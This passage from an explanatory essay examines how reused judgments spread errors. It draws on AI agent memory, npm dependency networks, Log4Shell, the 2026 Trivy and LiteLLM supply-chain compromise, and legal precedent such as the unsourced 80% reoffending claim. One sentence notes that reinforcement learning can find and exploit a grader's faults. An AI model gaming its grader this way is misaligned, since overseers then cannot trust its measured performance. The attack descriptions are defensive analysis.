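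These results show that stored lessons can do harm, but not that they do it by reproducing errors. A lesson that is true of one task could do harm when the agent applies it to another, even if nobody has rewritten it. Wang and colleagues found that suspect lessons were associated with later suspect lessons, but acknowledge that this doesn't establish cause. Their method also doesn't completely remove a lesson's influence, because a discarded lesson still affects what the agent does, and the record of that stays in memory.

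### Experience that goes out of date

A memory can also be correct when the agent stores it but become outdated later. Suppose the marketplace cuts its return period from 30 days to 14. Every old case in which the agent correctly approved a return after three weeks would then be a bad example.

A long memory could make this worse through double counting. Ten old cases that allow returns after three weeks may all come from one policy that no longer applies, yet they can look like ten separate pieces of evidence for the 30-day limit.

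Deleting rarely used memories won't necessarily solve this. Xiong and colleagues found that such deletion could help keep performance steady when the mix of tasks changed, but in their test the old answers were still correct. Customers often ask about returns, so the agent would keep retrieving the outdated cases and the system wouldn't delete them. If each case were linked to its underlying policy, the marketplace could find every case that relied on it on the day the policy changed.

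## What does the software supply chain show about shared dependencies?

Software developers already keep much of the record of dependencies that AI agents usually lack. Their programs list the other code they use, and researchers can combine these lists to see how far a fault in one piece of code could spread.

A package is a bundle of reusable code published in an online registry. JavaScript programmers use a registry called npm, Python programmers use PyPI, and Java programmers use Maven Central. Suppose the marketplace's website uses a package that draws sales charts, and that package uses another to format dates. The chart package is a direct dependency of the website, and the date package is an indirect one. The marketplace's developers chose only the chart package, but the installer downloads both.

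A package can require one exact version of a dependency or accept a range, such as version 2.0 or later. With a range, the next installation automatically gets the newest version that fits, whether it repairs a fault or introduces one. Developers who want identical installations can use a lock file, which keeps every direct and indirect dependency at the same version until someone regenerates the file.

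### The npm network in 2018

*Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) mapped npm as of April 2018, when it had 676,539 packages. The average package had only 2.8 direct dependencies, but anyone who installed it was also trusting 79 other packages and the 39 maintainers who could publish new versions of them. Those packages all run with the full privileges of the program that uses them.

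The researchers also measured each package's reach, meaning the number of other packages that depend on it. About 80% of packages had no dependents, while each of the top five reached between 134,774 and 166,086 others, or up to a quarter of the registry. The average reach was about 230, which is hard to reconcile with the average of 79 dependencies per package. Both averages count the same pairs of packages from opposite ends, so they should be equal. Zimmermann and colleagues mention that the two measures are equivalent but don't explain the gap, so both averages are best treated as rough.

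Influence was even more concentrated among maintainers. Each of 391 maintainers could affect more than 10,000 packages, and 20 maintainers together could reach more than half of the registry. To find those 20, the researchers repeatedly added the maintainer who reached the most packages not already covered. Adding more maintainers made little difference because they mostly reached the same packages.

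An attacker can reach many packages through one that isn't among the most widely depended on. In 2018, someone used social engineering to get publishing rights for a package called event-stream, then used them to attack its users. 5,466 packages depended on event-stream directly or indirectly, and 1,165 other packages had at least as many dependents. Failures can also spread without an attack. When left-pad, a tiny utility, disappeared from npm in March 2016, a large share of all packages became unavailable because they depended on it directly or indirectly.

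These counts are now old. Sonatype, which runs Maven Central, reported in 2026 that downloads from the four largest registries had reached 9.8 trillion a year, up 67%. That figure measures how much people use shared code, so it can't be used to check whether 20 maintainers could still reach half of npm. Some of the old worries remain. Developers surveyed for *Understanding npm Developers' Practices, Challenges, and Recommendations for Secure Package Development* (2026) named widely used but unmaintained packages as a security threat.

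### How much could vetting help?

Zimmermann and colleagues simulated what would happen if npm vetted its most influential packages. Once a package had passed, the simulation no longer counted it among the packages that users had to take on trust. Starting from about 80, the average fell as follows:

| Packages vetted | Unvetted packages in an average install |
| --- | --- |
| 300 | 40 |
| 1,500 | 8 |
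| 4,000 | 3 |

Vetting the first 300 packages cuts the average number of unvetted packages behind an install by 40, while vetting the last 2,500 cuts it by only about five. Vetting maintainers gave similar results. Vetting about 140 of them would halve the number of unvetted maintainers behind an average install, and vetting about 600 would bring it below five.

Vetting 0.2% of the registry would cut exposure tenfold, but the work would never be finished, because packages keep changing. One new release of each of the top 400 packages adds up to more than 100,000 changed lines of code. If a reviewer could check 200 lines an hour, that would take more than 500 hours.

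The simulation also assumes that vetting never misses anything. Suppose every package is equally likely to have a serious fault, and reviewers catch 60% of the faults in the packages they vet. Vetting 300 packages would then reduce the expected number of faulty packages in an average install by 30% instead of 50%.

More importantly, the simulation measures exposure rather than harm, so a package that formats dates counts as much as one that handles passwords. Vetting the popular packages would prevent less harm than the table suggests if most serious faults were in obscure, abandoned ones, and could prevent more if attackers preferred popular packages.

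### Log4Shell

Log4j is a free Java library that records what a program does, such as the names people enter when they try to sign in. In 2013, a contributor proposed a feature that let Log4j look up information stored elsewhere, and the volunteers who ran the project reviewed and accepted the code. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba reported that the feature was dangerous. An attacker who got a certain kind of instruction into the log, perhaps just by typing it into a sign-in box, could make the program fetch and run the attacker's code. The flaw, known as Log4Shell, became public on December 9, and the project released a fixed version the next day. This account comes from the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), an official US investigation.

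The Log4j flaw resembles a systematic error in a shared scorer. Ordinary users don't type the instructions that trigger it, so eight years of normal use did little to expose it.

The Board concluded that a focused review by someone who understood the feature's security risks could have caught the flaw in 2013, but the volunteers had no such reviewer. The developers told the Board that automated security tests would have missed it.

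Google (2021) searched Maven Central a week after the Log4j flaw was disclosed and found 35,863 packages that depended on the affected code, more than 8% of the total. It later lowered the count to about 17,000, or 4%, once it was clear that only one of Log4j's two main components had the flaw. Even 4% was unusually high for Maven Central, where the average security flaw affected 2% of packages and the median flaw affected less than 0.1%.

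In the original count, only about 7,000 packages depended on Log4j directly. In more than 80% of all the packages counted, Log4j was more than one level down in the chain of dependencies. It was most often five levels down, and in some packages it was nine.

Depth matters because Java packages usually name the exact version of each package they use, so they don't pick up repairs automatically. If Log4j is five levels down, the package that uses it directly has to release an update, then the package that uses that one, and so on, for five updates in all. If each maintainer had a 90% chance of updating, all five updates would happen only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). One abandoned package can block the repair for everything above it. Developers of a finished program can often get around this by specifying the repaired version themselves, but they first have to know that the program includes Log4j.

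Many organizations didn't know where they used Log4j. There was no list of its users, so it was a very large case of the undeclared consumers that Sculley and colleagues described at Google. One US government department spent 33,000 hours on its response, or about 16 years of full-time work for one person. Some organizations already kept software bills of materials, which list the components in a program, but none of the groups representing them that spoke to the Cyber Safety Review Board reported using the lists to find Log4j. The lists were inconsistent and often left out version numbers.

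Researchers soon found more flaws in Log4j after the first fix, and its maintainers released three more upgrades by the end of December. Organizations that had rushed to install the first fix had to upgrade again.

Repairs came quickly at first. Google found that 13% of the affected packages had a repaired version within a week, and that 25% of a smaller, revised list of affected packages had one by December 19. But for earlier critical flaws on Maven Central, fewer than half of the affected packages had ever been repaired. The Board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

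According to Sonatype's *Log4j in 2025* (2025), 13% of that year's 299,643,258 Log4j downloads still had the Log4Shell flaw, four years after safe versions came out. Downloads are an imperfect measure, because one neglected automated system can download the same old version every day. But data from running software is similar. According to ITPro's *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?*, the security company Contrast Security found in late 2024 that 12% of Java applications still used vulnerable versions.

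Confirmed harm was much smaller than exposure. Five days after the disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts per second to exploit the flaw, though many such attempts came from researchers looking for vulnerable systems. Criminals used the flaw in some ransomware attacks, but by July 2022 the Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure, and it found less exploitation than many experts had predicted. It also warned that nobody had complete figures, because most victims didn't have to report anything.

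### How a security scanner became a way in

Trivy is a free program that scans software for known security flaws. Many organizations run it automatically every time they build a new version of their software. The build system often holds passwords and digital keys, including the ones needed to publish packages, so a scanner that runs there may be able to read them.

Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, describes an attack on the project in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). In late February 2026, attackers exploited a mistake in the project's automation settings and stole an access token. The Trivy team disclosed the break-in on March 1 and replaced its credentials, but missed some. On March 19, the attackers used their remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy.

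They also tampered with trivy-action, a component that runs the scanner inside build systems. Users choose a version of it by its tag, a label that points to a particular copy of the code. The attackers changed 76 of the 77 tags to point to malicious code, so an organization that had deliberately stayed on an old, trusted version ran the malware at its next build. The malware stole credentials and then ran the normal scan, so the results looked the same as before.

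The malicious version of Trivy was available for about three hours, and the altered tags were active for about 12 hours. On March 22, the attackers got back in and published two more malicious versions.

According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), a token exposed through the security scanner Trivy led to malicious releases of two Python packages, telnyx and LiteLLM. LiteLLM connects programs to AI models from many companies. Dholakia and Jaff's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) says that its malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes on March 24. Datadog Security Labs' *Litellm And Telnyx Compromised On Pypi* (2026) links the same campaign to attacks on npm packages and on KICS, another security scanner.

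Anyone who ran the malicious code was exposed, but few organizations have confirmed that they were harmed. The Apache Software Foundation's *Trivy Security Incident* (2026) reports that a small number of the foundation's projects used trivy-action, which is evidence of exposure but not of harm. Hartman (2026), who tracked the campaign for the SANS Internet Storm Center, lists the company Mercor AI as the first confirmed victim.

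The European Commission was another. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, concluded "with high confidence" that attackers got in through Trivy. The Commission had received a malicious version through its normal updates, the timing matched, and the attackers targeted the kind of cloud credentials the malware was built to steal. Between March 19, when they obtained a key, and March 25, when the Commission cut off their access, they copied data from websites belonging to up to 71 clients of the Commission's hosting service, at least 29 of them other EU bodies. The stolen files, about 92 gigabytes when compressed, appeared online on March 28.

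A checking tool can therefore be one of the most widely shared dependencies, and the usual counts may leave it out. Zimmermann and colleagues' main figures excluded tools that developers use only while writing software. When they included those tools, they found that eslint-scope, part of a program that checks JavaScript code, reached more than 100,000 packages. Attackers had used eslint-scope to steal files in 2018, much as attackers later used Trivy.

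This doesn't mean that organizations should stop using scanners. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 5% chance per year of a break-in through a known flaw, which makes 50 break-ins a year. A shared scanner prevents 80% of them, leaving 10, but has a 0.5% chance per year of being the way in to all 1,000 companies. The average is then about 15 break-ins a year, far fewer than before. But it consists of about 10 in a normal year and 1,000 in one year out of 200. (These numbers are invented.)

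### Fast and slow updates

Log4Shell lasted because updates were slow, but installing updates quickly helped the Trivy attack succeed. One compromise is to wait a day or so before installing any new release. This would have kept out the malicious versions of Trivy and LiteLLM, which were available for only hours or minutes.

But even a day's delay could be dangerous. One company saw a surge of scans for vulnerable systems less than two hours after Log4Shell became public. A delay also works only if someone else finds the problem in the meantime. It would not have helped with trivy-action, where the attackers changed what the old version labels pointed to. Identifying code by a hash of its exact content protects against this, because the hash no longer matches if anyone changes the code.

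Aqua adds code from the free version of Trivy to its commercial product after a delay, and staff review the code first. The company found no sign that the attack affected the commercial product. This is mild evidence that delay and review help, but Aqua also builds the product on separate systems, which might have protected it without them.

Knowing where a release came from also doesn't show that it is safe. After the March attack, LiteLLM introduced a new release system, which its *Security Update* (2026) describes as having isolated environments and stronger security checks. LiteLLM reports that this system built, signed and published another malicious version on October 21, 2026. A digital signature shows that a release came from the right source and hasn't been altered since, but if attackers control the source, their release gets a valid signature too. Similarly, a record that the marketplace's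 fraud team issued a label doesn't show that the label is right.

### Where the comparison with judgments breaks down

Dependencies between packages are much easier to trace than dependencies between judgments. Zimmermann and colleagues built their map from npm's public records, without downloading the packages. Hong and colleagues had to trace the ancestry of AI models by hand, and a decision based on an agent's note may leave no record of the note. Even software records have gaps. JFrog's *Log4j Vulnerability Alert* found that searching lists of dependencies missed some copies of Log4j. Organizations will probably find an unlabeled conclusion harder to trace than a named library with numbered versions.

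Software is also easier to repair than a wrong judgment. The Log4j project could fix the code once, and everyone could then install the same fix. A wrong judgment may have no such fix. If the marketplace deletes the phone seller's fraud label, it still has to reconsider each withheld payout and hidden listing, and the right correction may differ from case to case.

The Trivy attack is closer to this situation. Aqua could delete the malicious versions, but deleting them did not secure the credentials they had already stolen. Every affected organization had to work out which of its keys the malware could have read and replace them. Aqua's experience in March shows what can happen when an organization misses a few keys.

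Reach can also overstate harm more for packages than for judgments, because a program may install a large package for one function and never run the faulty part. Zimmermann and colleagues found that up to 40% of npm packages relied on code with a publicly known flaw, but cautioned that a flawed library need not cause a security problem if it is used safely. In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two Python ones, including a package from the AI company Mistral. According to LiteLLM, the malware in Mistral's package ran only when a program loaded the package, so unloaded copies would have done nothing. The malware in LiteLLM's own March release, however, ran as soon as someone installed it. By contrast, a system that reads a fraud label when making a decision takes the label into account, although the label may not change the outcome.

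On the other hand, a bad package can do more damage per user than a bad judgment. A malicious npm package can read files and send them anywhere, whatever its stated purpose, while a wrong fraud label affects only the decisions that use it. In the Trivy case, the harm came from the access that organizations had given the scanner, not from its scan results. Most stored labels and reward models have no such access. AI agents that can run programs or use passwords are more like software packages in this respect.

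Both incidents also involved people who were looking for weaknesses. Attackers choose targets with a large reach and search for the rare input that triggers a fault. Nobody seeks out and exploits most wrong labels this way, so those errors spread only through ordinary use. Reinforcement learning is an exception, since training can find and exploit a grader's faults without any attacker.

Finally, people can usually agree on whether a package is faulty. Once researchers understood Log4Shell, anyone could check a version number against the list of affected versions. But people may disagree about whether a judgment is wrong, and those who have relied on it may have good reasons to want it left unchanged.

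## What does legal precedent show about reusing earlier rulings?

Courts often have to decide what to do about an earlier ruling that may be wrong. In common-law systems, such as those of England and the United States, judges make much of the law case by case, and a ruling that guides later ones becomes a precedent. *Learning While Setting Precedents* (Chen and Eraslan, 2020) describes two kinds of precedent in US law, binding and persuasive. A court must follow a binding precedent wherever it applies, and a higher court's rulings bind the lower courts in its region. Rulings by lower courts or by courts in other regions are persuasive, so a judge can learn from them but doesn't have to follow them.

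Suppose a court makes a landlord pay for a tenant's fall because a stair was broken and the landlord knew about it. A later court will normally follow that ruling on the same facts, even if it thinks the ruling was a mistake. But if the second tenant had climbed over a barrier to reach the stair, the court could distinguish the precedent, which means pointing to a new fact that justifies a different result even if the first ruling was right. A court can also overrule a precedent, so that it no longer constrains anyone. Perry (2023), in *Precedent and Fairness*, notes that courts don't overrule their own precedents just because they believe they decided them wrongly.

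The reasons that were enough to decide a case bind later courts. Those courts don't have to accept every factual statement in the opinion, but they can still repeat one.

### The 80% claim

Robert Lile, a prisoner in Kansas, refused to list his past sexual activities on a form for a treatment program. His answers could have exposed him to new charges. The prison punished his refusal with a transfer to a higher-security unit. In *McKune v. Lile* (2002), the US Supreme Court ruled against him 5–4. Justice Kennedy, writing for four of the justices, said that estimates of reoffending among untreated sex offenders went as high as 80% and called the risk "frightening and high".

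*Frightening and High* (Ellman and Ellman, 2015) traced the 80% figure to its origin. Kennedy's opinion cited only a 1988 US Department of Justice manual on treating imprisoned sex offenders. The manual cited only a 1986 article in *Psychology Today*, a popular magazine, and the article cited no source. The article was about a counseling program that one of its authors ran in an Oregon prison, and it contrasted the 80% with a lower rate, also unsupported, for men who completed the program. Kennedy probably found the manual through a brief the federal government filed in support of Kansas.

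The claim gained authority as it passed from the manual into the Court's opinions. The manual's preface included a disclaimer that its contents were the authors' views and not necessarily the department's, but the Court's opinion did not repeat it. A year later, in *Smith v. Doe* (2003), Kennedy wrote for a majority that upheld Alaska's public register of sex offenders. He quoted his own phrase, "frightening and high", but applied it to sex offenders in general. He left out the word "untreated" and the number, which someone could have checked.

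A second phrase spread in a similar way. The government's brief in *Smith* described sex offenders as the "least likely to be cured" and the most likely to reoffend. It cited a 1998 Justice Department publication, a collection of conference speeches with a disclaimer on its cover sheet. The words came from a Texas state senator, who had introduced them as something she liked to say. A California ballot measure later attributed them to a Justice Department report, and California's Supreme Court repeated the attribution.

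Real rates of reoffending seem to be far lower. Ellman and Ellman rely on a 2014 analysis by Karl Hanson and colleagues, which combined 21 studies of 7,740 released sex offenders. Within five years, about 2% of the low-risk group, 7% of the moderate-risk group and nearly 20% of the high-risk group had committed another sex offense. The average, weighted by group size, was just under 10%. After 15 years, the high-risk group's rate was 32%. Most of the studies came from outside the United States, and they counted only charges or convictions, so they missed undetected crimes. But for the true rate to be 80% rather than 10%, seven in eight reoffenders would have to go undetected.

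### What 91 repetitions show

A search of a legal database found that by 2015 the phrase "frightening and high" had appeared in 91 judicial opinions and in briefs in 101 cases. These counts show how widely the phrase was used, but not how many cases would have ended differently without it, which matters most.

Ellman and Ellman describe two state supreme court opinions that quoted *Smith*. Iowa's court upheld limits on where a convicted man could live, saying that "numerous authorities" had acknowledged the frightening and high risk of reoffending, but it cited only Kennedy's words in *Smith*. The Kansas court upheld lifetime supervision for a man of 25 who had had sex with a girl of 15, although a prison psychologist had testified that he was unlikely to reoffend. However, the Kansas court was considering whether the legislature could reasonably worry about reoffending, and a rate well below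 80% might have satisfied it.

The search could also have picked up dissents, or judges who quoted the phrase to reject it, and it would miss judges who relied on the idea in other words. In 2014, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court struck down a law that automatically put many juvenile offenders on a register for 25 years, because most of them were unlikely to reoffend. In the same opinion, the court contrasted them with adult sex offenders, who it said had a high likelihood of reoffending. Ellman and Ellman point out that the five-year reoffending rates for low-risk and moderate-risk adults fall within the 2–7% range the court gave for juveniles.

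Researchers who study precedent have difficulty telling whether an earlier ruling influenced a later one. Lindquist and Cross, who set out to measure the effect of precedent on judges, say they can't determine whether any particular decision was based on it. Chang and Miller, in *Decay of Precedents in State Supreme Courts*, use citations as a rough measure of influence, but acknowledge that judges may add them to look authoritative or to disguise their own preferences.

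In Chang and Miller's sample, about 10% of published opinions were never cited, and citations to the rest fell by a roughly constant proportion each year. They mention an earlier study of California's Supreme Court in which the chance of citation halved about every seven years. At that rate, a ruling's lifetime total is about 11 times its citations in the first year, even if nobody overrules it. However, a ruling's content can survive after courts stop citing it. For example, a judge who cites *Smith* for the risk of reoffending doesn't need to mention *McKune* or the magazine.

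### Why a careful court may leave mistakes in place

A judge could have looked up the source of the 80% claim in an afternoon, but judges can't check everything. *A Theory of Rational Jurisprudence* (Baker and Mezzetti, 2010) models a court that wants only good results but has limited resources. The court can investigate a new case at cost C and learn the right answer, or follow the closest earlier ruling at no cost and risk a mistake that causes a loss of L to society.

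One of their examples, simplified here with invented numbers, concerns children who trespass in a sand pit and get hurt. A court has held the owner liable for an injury to a four-year-old, but not for one to a 16-year-old. The right cutoff lies somewhere between those ages, and the court considers every age in that range equally likely. If a six-year-old's case comes up, following the first ruling is a mistake only if the cutoff is between four and six, which has a probability of 2/12, or 17%. If a mistake costs $100,000, the expected loss is about $17,000, so a $30,000 investigation isn't worth it. For a ten-year-old, either precedent has a 50% chance of being wrong, so the expected loss is $50,000 and the court investigates.

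If an investigation costs $60,000, no case is worth investigating for its own sake, because the closer precedent is never more than 50% likely to be wrong. A court that thinks ahead may still investigate some cases, since the answers will help with later ones. But each answer narrows the unsettled range, so fewer future cases benefit. Baker and Mezzetti proved that if C is more than half of L, the court will eventually stop investigating before it finds the true cutoff. It stops once the unsettled range, as a share of all possible cases, is no wider than

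4(1 − δ)(2C − L) / (δL),

where δ is the weight the court gives to the next case relative to the present one. With the costs above and a δ of 0.9, this is about 9%. The court then puts the cutoff in the middle of the range and leaves it there. Every case that falls between this cutoff and the true one will get the wrong result, but finding the true one would cost more than the mistakes do.

Learning can also make a court treat like cases differently. At a cost of $30,000, a court that ignored the future would apply the four-year-old's precedent to any child under about seven and a half. If it then investigates an eight-year-old's case and finds the owner not liable, the cutoff must be between four and eight. A seven-year-old is closer to the new ruling than to the old one, so the court would no longer hold the owner liable in a seven-year-old's case, as it would have before.

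Baker and Mezzetti assume that an investigated ruling is always right, and suggest that occasional mistakes would cancel out in the long run. This leaves out errors like the 80% claim, which a court made after hearing the case in full. They also assume that cases arrive at random. Schauer, writing in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, argues that judges can set a distorted rule when the case in front of them is unlike the others the rule will cover. If the first child hurt in the sand pit had been a trained climber, the court might have set a poor rule for other children.

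### Binding rulings and early care

A court may be more careful if it could be stuck with a bad ruling. Suppose it can either guess, with a 20% chance of a mistake that costs 100, or investigate at a cost of 30. There is also a 10% chance that the same question will come up later with 1,000 at stake. If the first ruling won't be binding, the court can guess now and investigate only if the question comes up again, at an expected cost of 0.2 × 100 + 0.1 × 30 = 23. If the ruling will be binding, guessing has an expected cost of 0.2 × 100 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 40, so the court does better to investigate now for 30.

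In Chen and Eraslan's model, this effect reverses over time. Once there are many rulings, a court has less reason to investigate because it may have to follow a ruling even if it finds that the ruling is wrong. In an earlier three-period version from 2016, the judge investigates more under binding precedent than under persuasive precedent in the first period, but less in the second and third.

Binding precedent can therefore improve rulings overall, even though it also preserves mistakes. This is more likely when investigations take little effort relative to what is at stake. When they take a lot of effort, the extra care at the start does not make up for the mistakes that become permanent. Chen and Eraslan leave the judge's own effort out of this comparison, and their result is theoretical, with no data on real judges.

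It suggests that making the marketplace's fraud labels harder to remove could encourage more careful labeling. This would work only if whoever creates the labels also bears the consequences of wrong ones, since making labels permanent doesn't by itself make a classifier more accurate.

### Do courts form cascades?

When many courts agree, they may have formed an information cascade, in which each decision-maker copies earlier choices and adds no information. The legal scholar Eric Talley doubts that this happens often, arguing that the conditions for it are highly restrictive. One reason is that judges write opinions, whereas people in the standard cascade model see only what others chose. A judge can read why two earlier courts agreed and notice if the second simply relied on the first.

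That protection depends on judges reading the earlier rulings closely, and a judge with little time may count the rulings and skip the reasons. The Iowa court's "numerous authorities" all had a single source, which shows how easily a judge can overstate how much independent support exists.

Lower courts must follow binding precedent whatever they believe about the evidence, so a long run of matching rulings doesn't prove that a cascade has formed. If a cascade does form among courts of equal rank, it may preserve a mistake for a long time in the United States, because the Supreme Court has to wait for an appeal and rarely reviews questions on which lower courts agree.

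### When one lawsuit settles a question for another

Precedent usually carries a legal rule to new cases, while issue preclusion carries over a finding about particular facts, such as whether a driver ran a red light. This makes issue preclusion the closest legal equivalent of a stored verdict. It prevents someone from disputing a point that a court has already decided against them. It applies only if the parties contested the point in the first lawsuit and the outcome depended on it.

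US courts long allowed a finding from one case to bind the parties in a later case only if both were bound by the first judgment. In 1971, the Supreme Court relaxed this requirement for patents by overruling a decision that had let a patent holder sue someone else over a patent that a court had already declared invalid. The harder question was whether a new plaintiff could hold a defendant to a finding from a case the defendant had lost to someone else.

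The legal scholar Brainerd Currie showed the danger of reusing a single ruling with a hypothetical railway accident that injures 50 passengers, who all sue separately. The railway wins the first 25 suits and loses the 26th. The remaining 24 passengers aren't bound by the first 25 rulings, because a court can't hold people to a judgment if they never had a chance to be heard. The railway was heard in all 26 suits, so it could be held to its loss. Currie argued that the 24 should not win automatically because of that one ruling.

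For example, suppose the railway was not to blame, and each jury has an independent 10% chance of wrongly blaming it. With 50 separate trials, the railway loses five on average. If every plaintiff after the first loss can rely on it, the railway loses about 41 on average. (The chance that it has lost at least once by suit *k* is 1 − 0.9^*k*, and the sum of these chances over 50 suits is about 41.) Sharing one fraud label makes errors occur together without changing their expected number, but this rule raises the expected number because the railway's losses carry over to later suits and its wins don't.

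*Res Judicata*, a 1964 note in the *Duke Law Journal*, proposes a compromise in which later plaintiffs can rely on an earlier plaintiff's win unless earlier verdicts conflict. Suppose a blameless railway faces 50 suits and has a 10% chance of losing any given trial. If it loses the first trial, it loses all 50 suits. If it wins, each of the other 49 suits gets its own trial. The expected number of wrong losses is 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × (49 × 0.1), or about 9.4, almost twice the 5 expected with separate trials.

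But the compromise benefits passengers if the railway was to blame. If each jury has a 10% chance of wrongly clearing it, about five passengers wrongly lose on average with separate trials, compared with 0.6 under the compromise. When the railway is equally likely to be blameless or to blame, both systems have the same expected number of errors. The compromise leads to fewer errors against passengers and more against the railway, and it avoids many trials.

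Reusing an earlier ruling can save a lot of trial time. The Duke note discusses a 1958 collision between an airliner and a US Air Force jet, which killed 49 people and led to suits in 11 jurisdictions. The first trial on whether the airline was negligent took 69 days. A court in Nevada then let the survivors of nine other victims rely on its result, so only the amount of compensation was left to decide. According to the note, this does put pressure on defendants to settle, because a loss in the first case carries over to all the others but a win does not.

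The U.S. Supreme Court's *Parklane Hosiery Co. v. Shore* (1979) set the rules for reusing earlier rulings in federal courts. Shareholders had sued a company over a misleading statement about a merger. Before their case came to trial, the government's financial regulator sued over the same statement and won a finding that it was misleading. The Court let the shareholders use that finding, although they still had to prove that the statement had harmed them and by how much.

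The Court left such decisions to trial judges but said they should normally refuse if the new plaintiff could easily have joined the first lawsuit. Otherwise, people would wait for someone else to win, since they could use a win and ignore a loss. Judges should also refuse if using the finding would be unfair to the defendant, which may be the case if the first claim was too small to be worth fighting. In one case, a defendant who had not appealed an award of $35,000 later faced claims for more than $7 million. It may also be unfair if an earlier judgment went the other way, as in Currie's example, or if the new court offers procedures that could easily lead to a different result, such as the chance to call witnesses who could not attend before.

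None of these exceptions applied to the company in *Parklane*. The shareholders probably couldn't have joined the regulator's lawsuit, and the company had every reason to defend itself fully in it. No earlier judgment contradicted the finding, and the Court saw no procedure available only in the shareholders' own lawsuit that was likely to change it.

### The case for keeping a mistaken precedent

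A simple reason for lower courts to follow rulings they think are wrong is that higher courts generally know more law. It is harder to explain why a supreme court should follow its own earlier rulings when it thinks they are wrong.

Perry argues that today's court is generally as likely to err as yesterday's. If two equally reliable courts disagree on a yes-or-no question, each has a 50% chance of being right, so the later court gains no accuracy by preferring its own view. Following the precedent also gives people in the same position the same treatment, which is fair if the earlier ruling was right. Perry concludes that courts should usually follow their own precedents, even ones they believe are mistaken.

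The argument is that the later court can't be sure which of the two rulings is mistaken, not that a mistake justifies its own repetition. Perry rejects the second idea because executing one innocent person is no reason at all to execute another.

The case for following an earlier ruling is weaker when the later court has better evidence. Suppose the first court had an 80% chance of being right and the second has 95%, and their errors are independent. If they disagree, the second is right 83% of the time. A court would have better evidence if it knew that a statistic in the earlier ruling came from an unsourced magazine article, as would a marketplace employee who reviewed an earlier judgment about a phone seller using the seller's bank records. Rereading the same arguments, or having a classifier score the same data again, adds no new evidence.

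Another defense of precedent is that people can plan more easily if the law stays the same, even if it is imperfect. Predictability matters to the marketplace's sellers too. *Stare decisis and judicial log-rolls* (Cameron, Kornhauser and Parameswaran, 2019) explains precedent as a compromise among judges who disagree. Each judge accepts some rulings that seem wrong in exchange for the others doing the same. This compromise has little relevance to a fraud label, because the marketplace's departments all want to know whether the same seller is honest.

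### What most automated reuse lacks

Ellman and Ellman could trace the 80% claim back through three documents because courts publish their reasons. Publishing them did not stop the error from spreading for more than a decade. A saved fraud label may consist of only two words and a date, leaving no reasons to trace.

Courts also hear from opposing parties, who have a reason to look for weaknesses in each other's evidence. The phone seller may not know that the label exists. If the marketplace had to satisfy the rules on issue preclusion, it could not use the label against him, because he was never heard. Even a hearing about the first payout might not be enough. With only $20 at stake and no idea that 999 more decisions would follow, he would have had little reason to fight.

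A claim can bypass these protections. Ellman and Ellman doubt that the magazine article's author would have qualified as an expert witness on reoffending at trial. But the claim probably reached the Supreme Court in a brief, so it never had to pass that test. Automated systems can have the same gap if they check what users submit but not what is already in their own files.

Distinguishing is harder still to automate. In 2015, California's Supreme Court held that the state could not apply the same residency restrictions to every paroled sex offender in San Diego County regardless of individual risk. It did not have to overturn *Smith* to reach that ruling. A semantic cache that treats a question about refurbished phones like one about new phones has no step for distinguishing cases, because it compares the questions without checking what the stored answer depended on. A system could do better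 if it saved the reasons for each judgment and checked whether they still applied, but this would add to the cost of running it.

Decisions that relied on an error can be easier to review in an automated system than in the courts. Judges can rule only on the cases that people bring, so correcting a fact in *Smith* would not reopen the 91 cases in which judges had quoted it. A marketplace that had recorded which decisions used the fraud label could review all 1,000 of them without waiting for anyone to complain.

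## How can the judgments on which most depends be found?

A record of which decisions used each judgment would also help the marketplace find its most influential judgments before any of them turned out to be wrong. The procedure has four steps:

1. Record lineage. Whenever a system makes a decision, it saves which judgments it used.
2. Build the graph, with an arrow from each judgment to every decision that used it.
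3. Follow the arrows forward from each judgment and count the decisions they lead to, counting each decision once. This is the judgment's reach.
4. Change the judgment, rerun a sample of those decisions and count how many come out differently. Scaling this up to all the decisions gives an estimate of the decisive count.

Lineage is easiest to record while the system runs. *CausalFlow* (2026), a method for tracing the failures of AI agents, automatically logs some links, such as those between a tool's response and the request that produced it, or between a reasoning step and the previous step and any observations it refers to. If an agent relies on an observation without referring to it, the log may not include that link.

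The reruns should use the original inputs and have no real effects, so that nobody gets paid twice. They must also carry the change through intermediate steps. If the marketplace removes the phone seller's fraud label, it must recalculate his reliability tier before it reruns the advertising decisions that use the tier. Language models can also give different answers to the same input. If 5% of decisions change when the marketplace reruns them with the label in place, and 6% change without it, the label accounts for only about one percentage point.

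### The label and the payment route

Suppose the marketplace has added more checks since it labeled the phone seller. The same 1,000 decisions still use the label, but bank details, delivery records and identity documents usually determine the outcome. The label now changes only 10 of the decisions.

The marketplace has also stored a finding that one payment route is reversible, meaning that the marketplace can recover money it sends that way. Only 200 payout decisions read this finding, but 120 of them would change if the finding changed, because the marketplace releases money early when it expects to be able to get it back.

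Typical results of a rerun test would be:

| | Seller label | Payment-route finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions that read it | 1,000 | 200 |
| Decisions rerun | 100 | 50 |
| Decisions that changed | 1 | 30 |
| Estimated decisive count | 10 | 120 |

The label ranks first by fan-out, but the finding ranks first in the rerun test. With these results, the 95% confidence interval for the number of decisions that depend on each judgment would run from 1 to about 54 for the label and from about 90 to 147 for the finding. So 150 reruns are enough to rank the two correctly, but not to measure the label's count precisely. About a third of the time, the 100 label reruns would show no changes, and even then as many as 30 of the 1,000 decisions could plausibly depend on the label.

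### What the graph can detect

The marketplace may have too many judgments to test them all. Reach helps narrow them down, because a judgment can't change more decisions than it reaches. Once the payment-route finding has a decisive count of 120, no judgment with a reach below 120 can have a higher count, if the graph is complete.

Several other measures take account of a judgment's position in the graph. PageRank, which Google's founders devised to rank web pages, gives a judgment a high score if other high-scoring judgments use it. Imagine someone who starts at a random point in the graph and keeps moving from each decision to one of the judgments it used, chosen at random. Now and then they jump to a random point instead. PageRank is the share of time they spend at each judgment:

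PR(v) = (1 − α)/N + α × the sum of PR(u)/k_u over every u that uses v,

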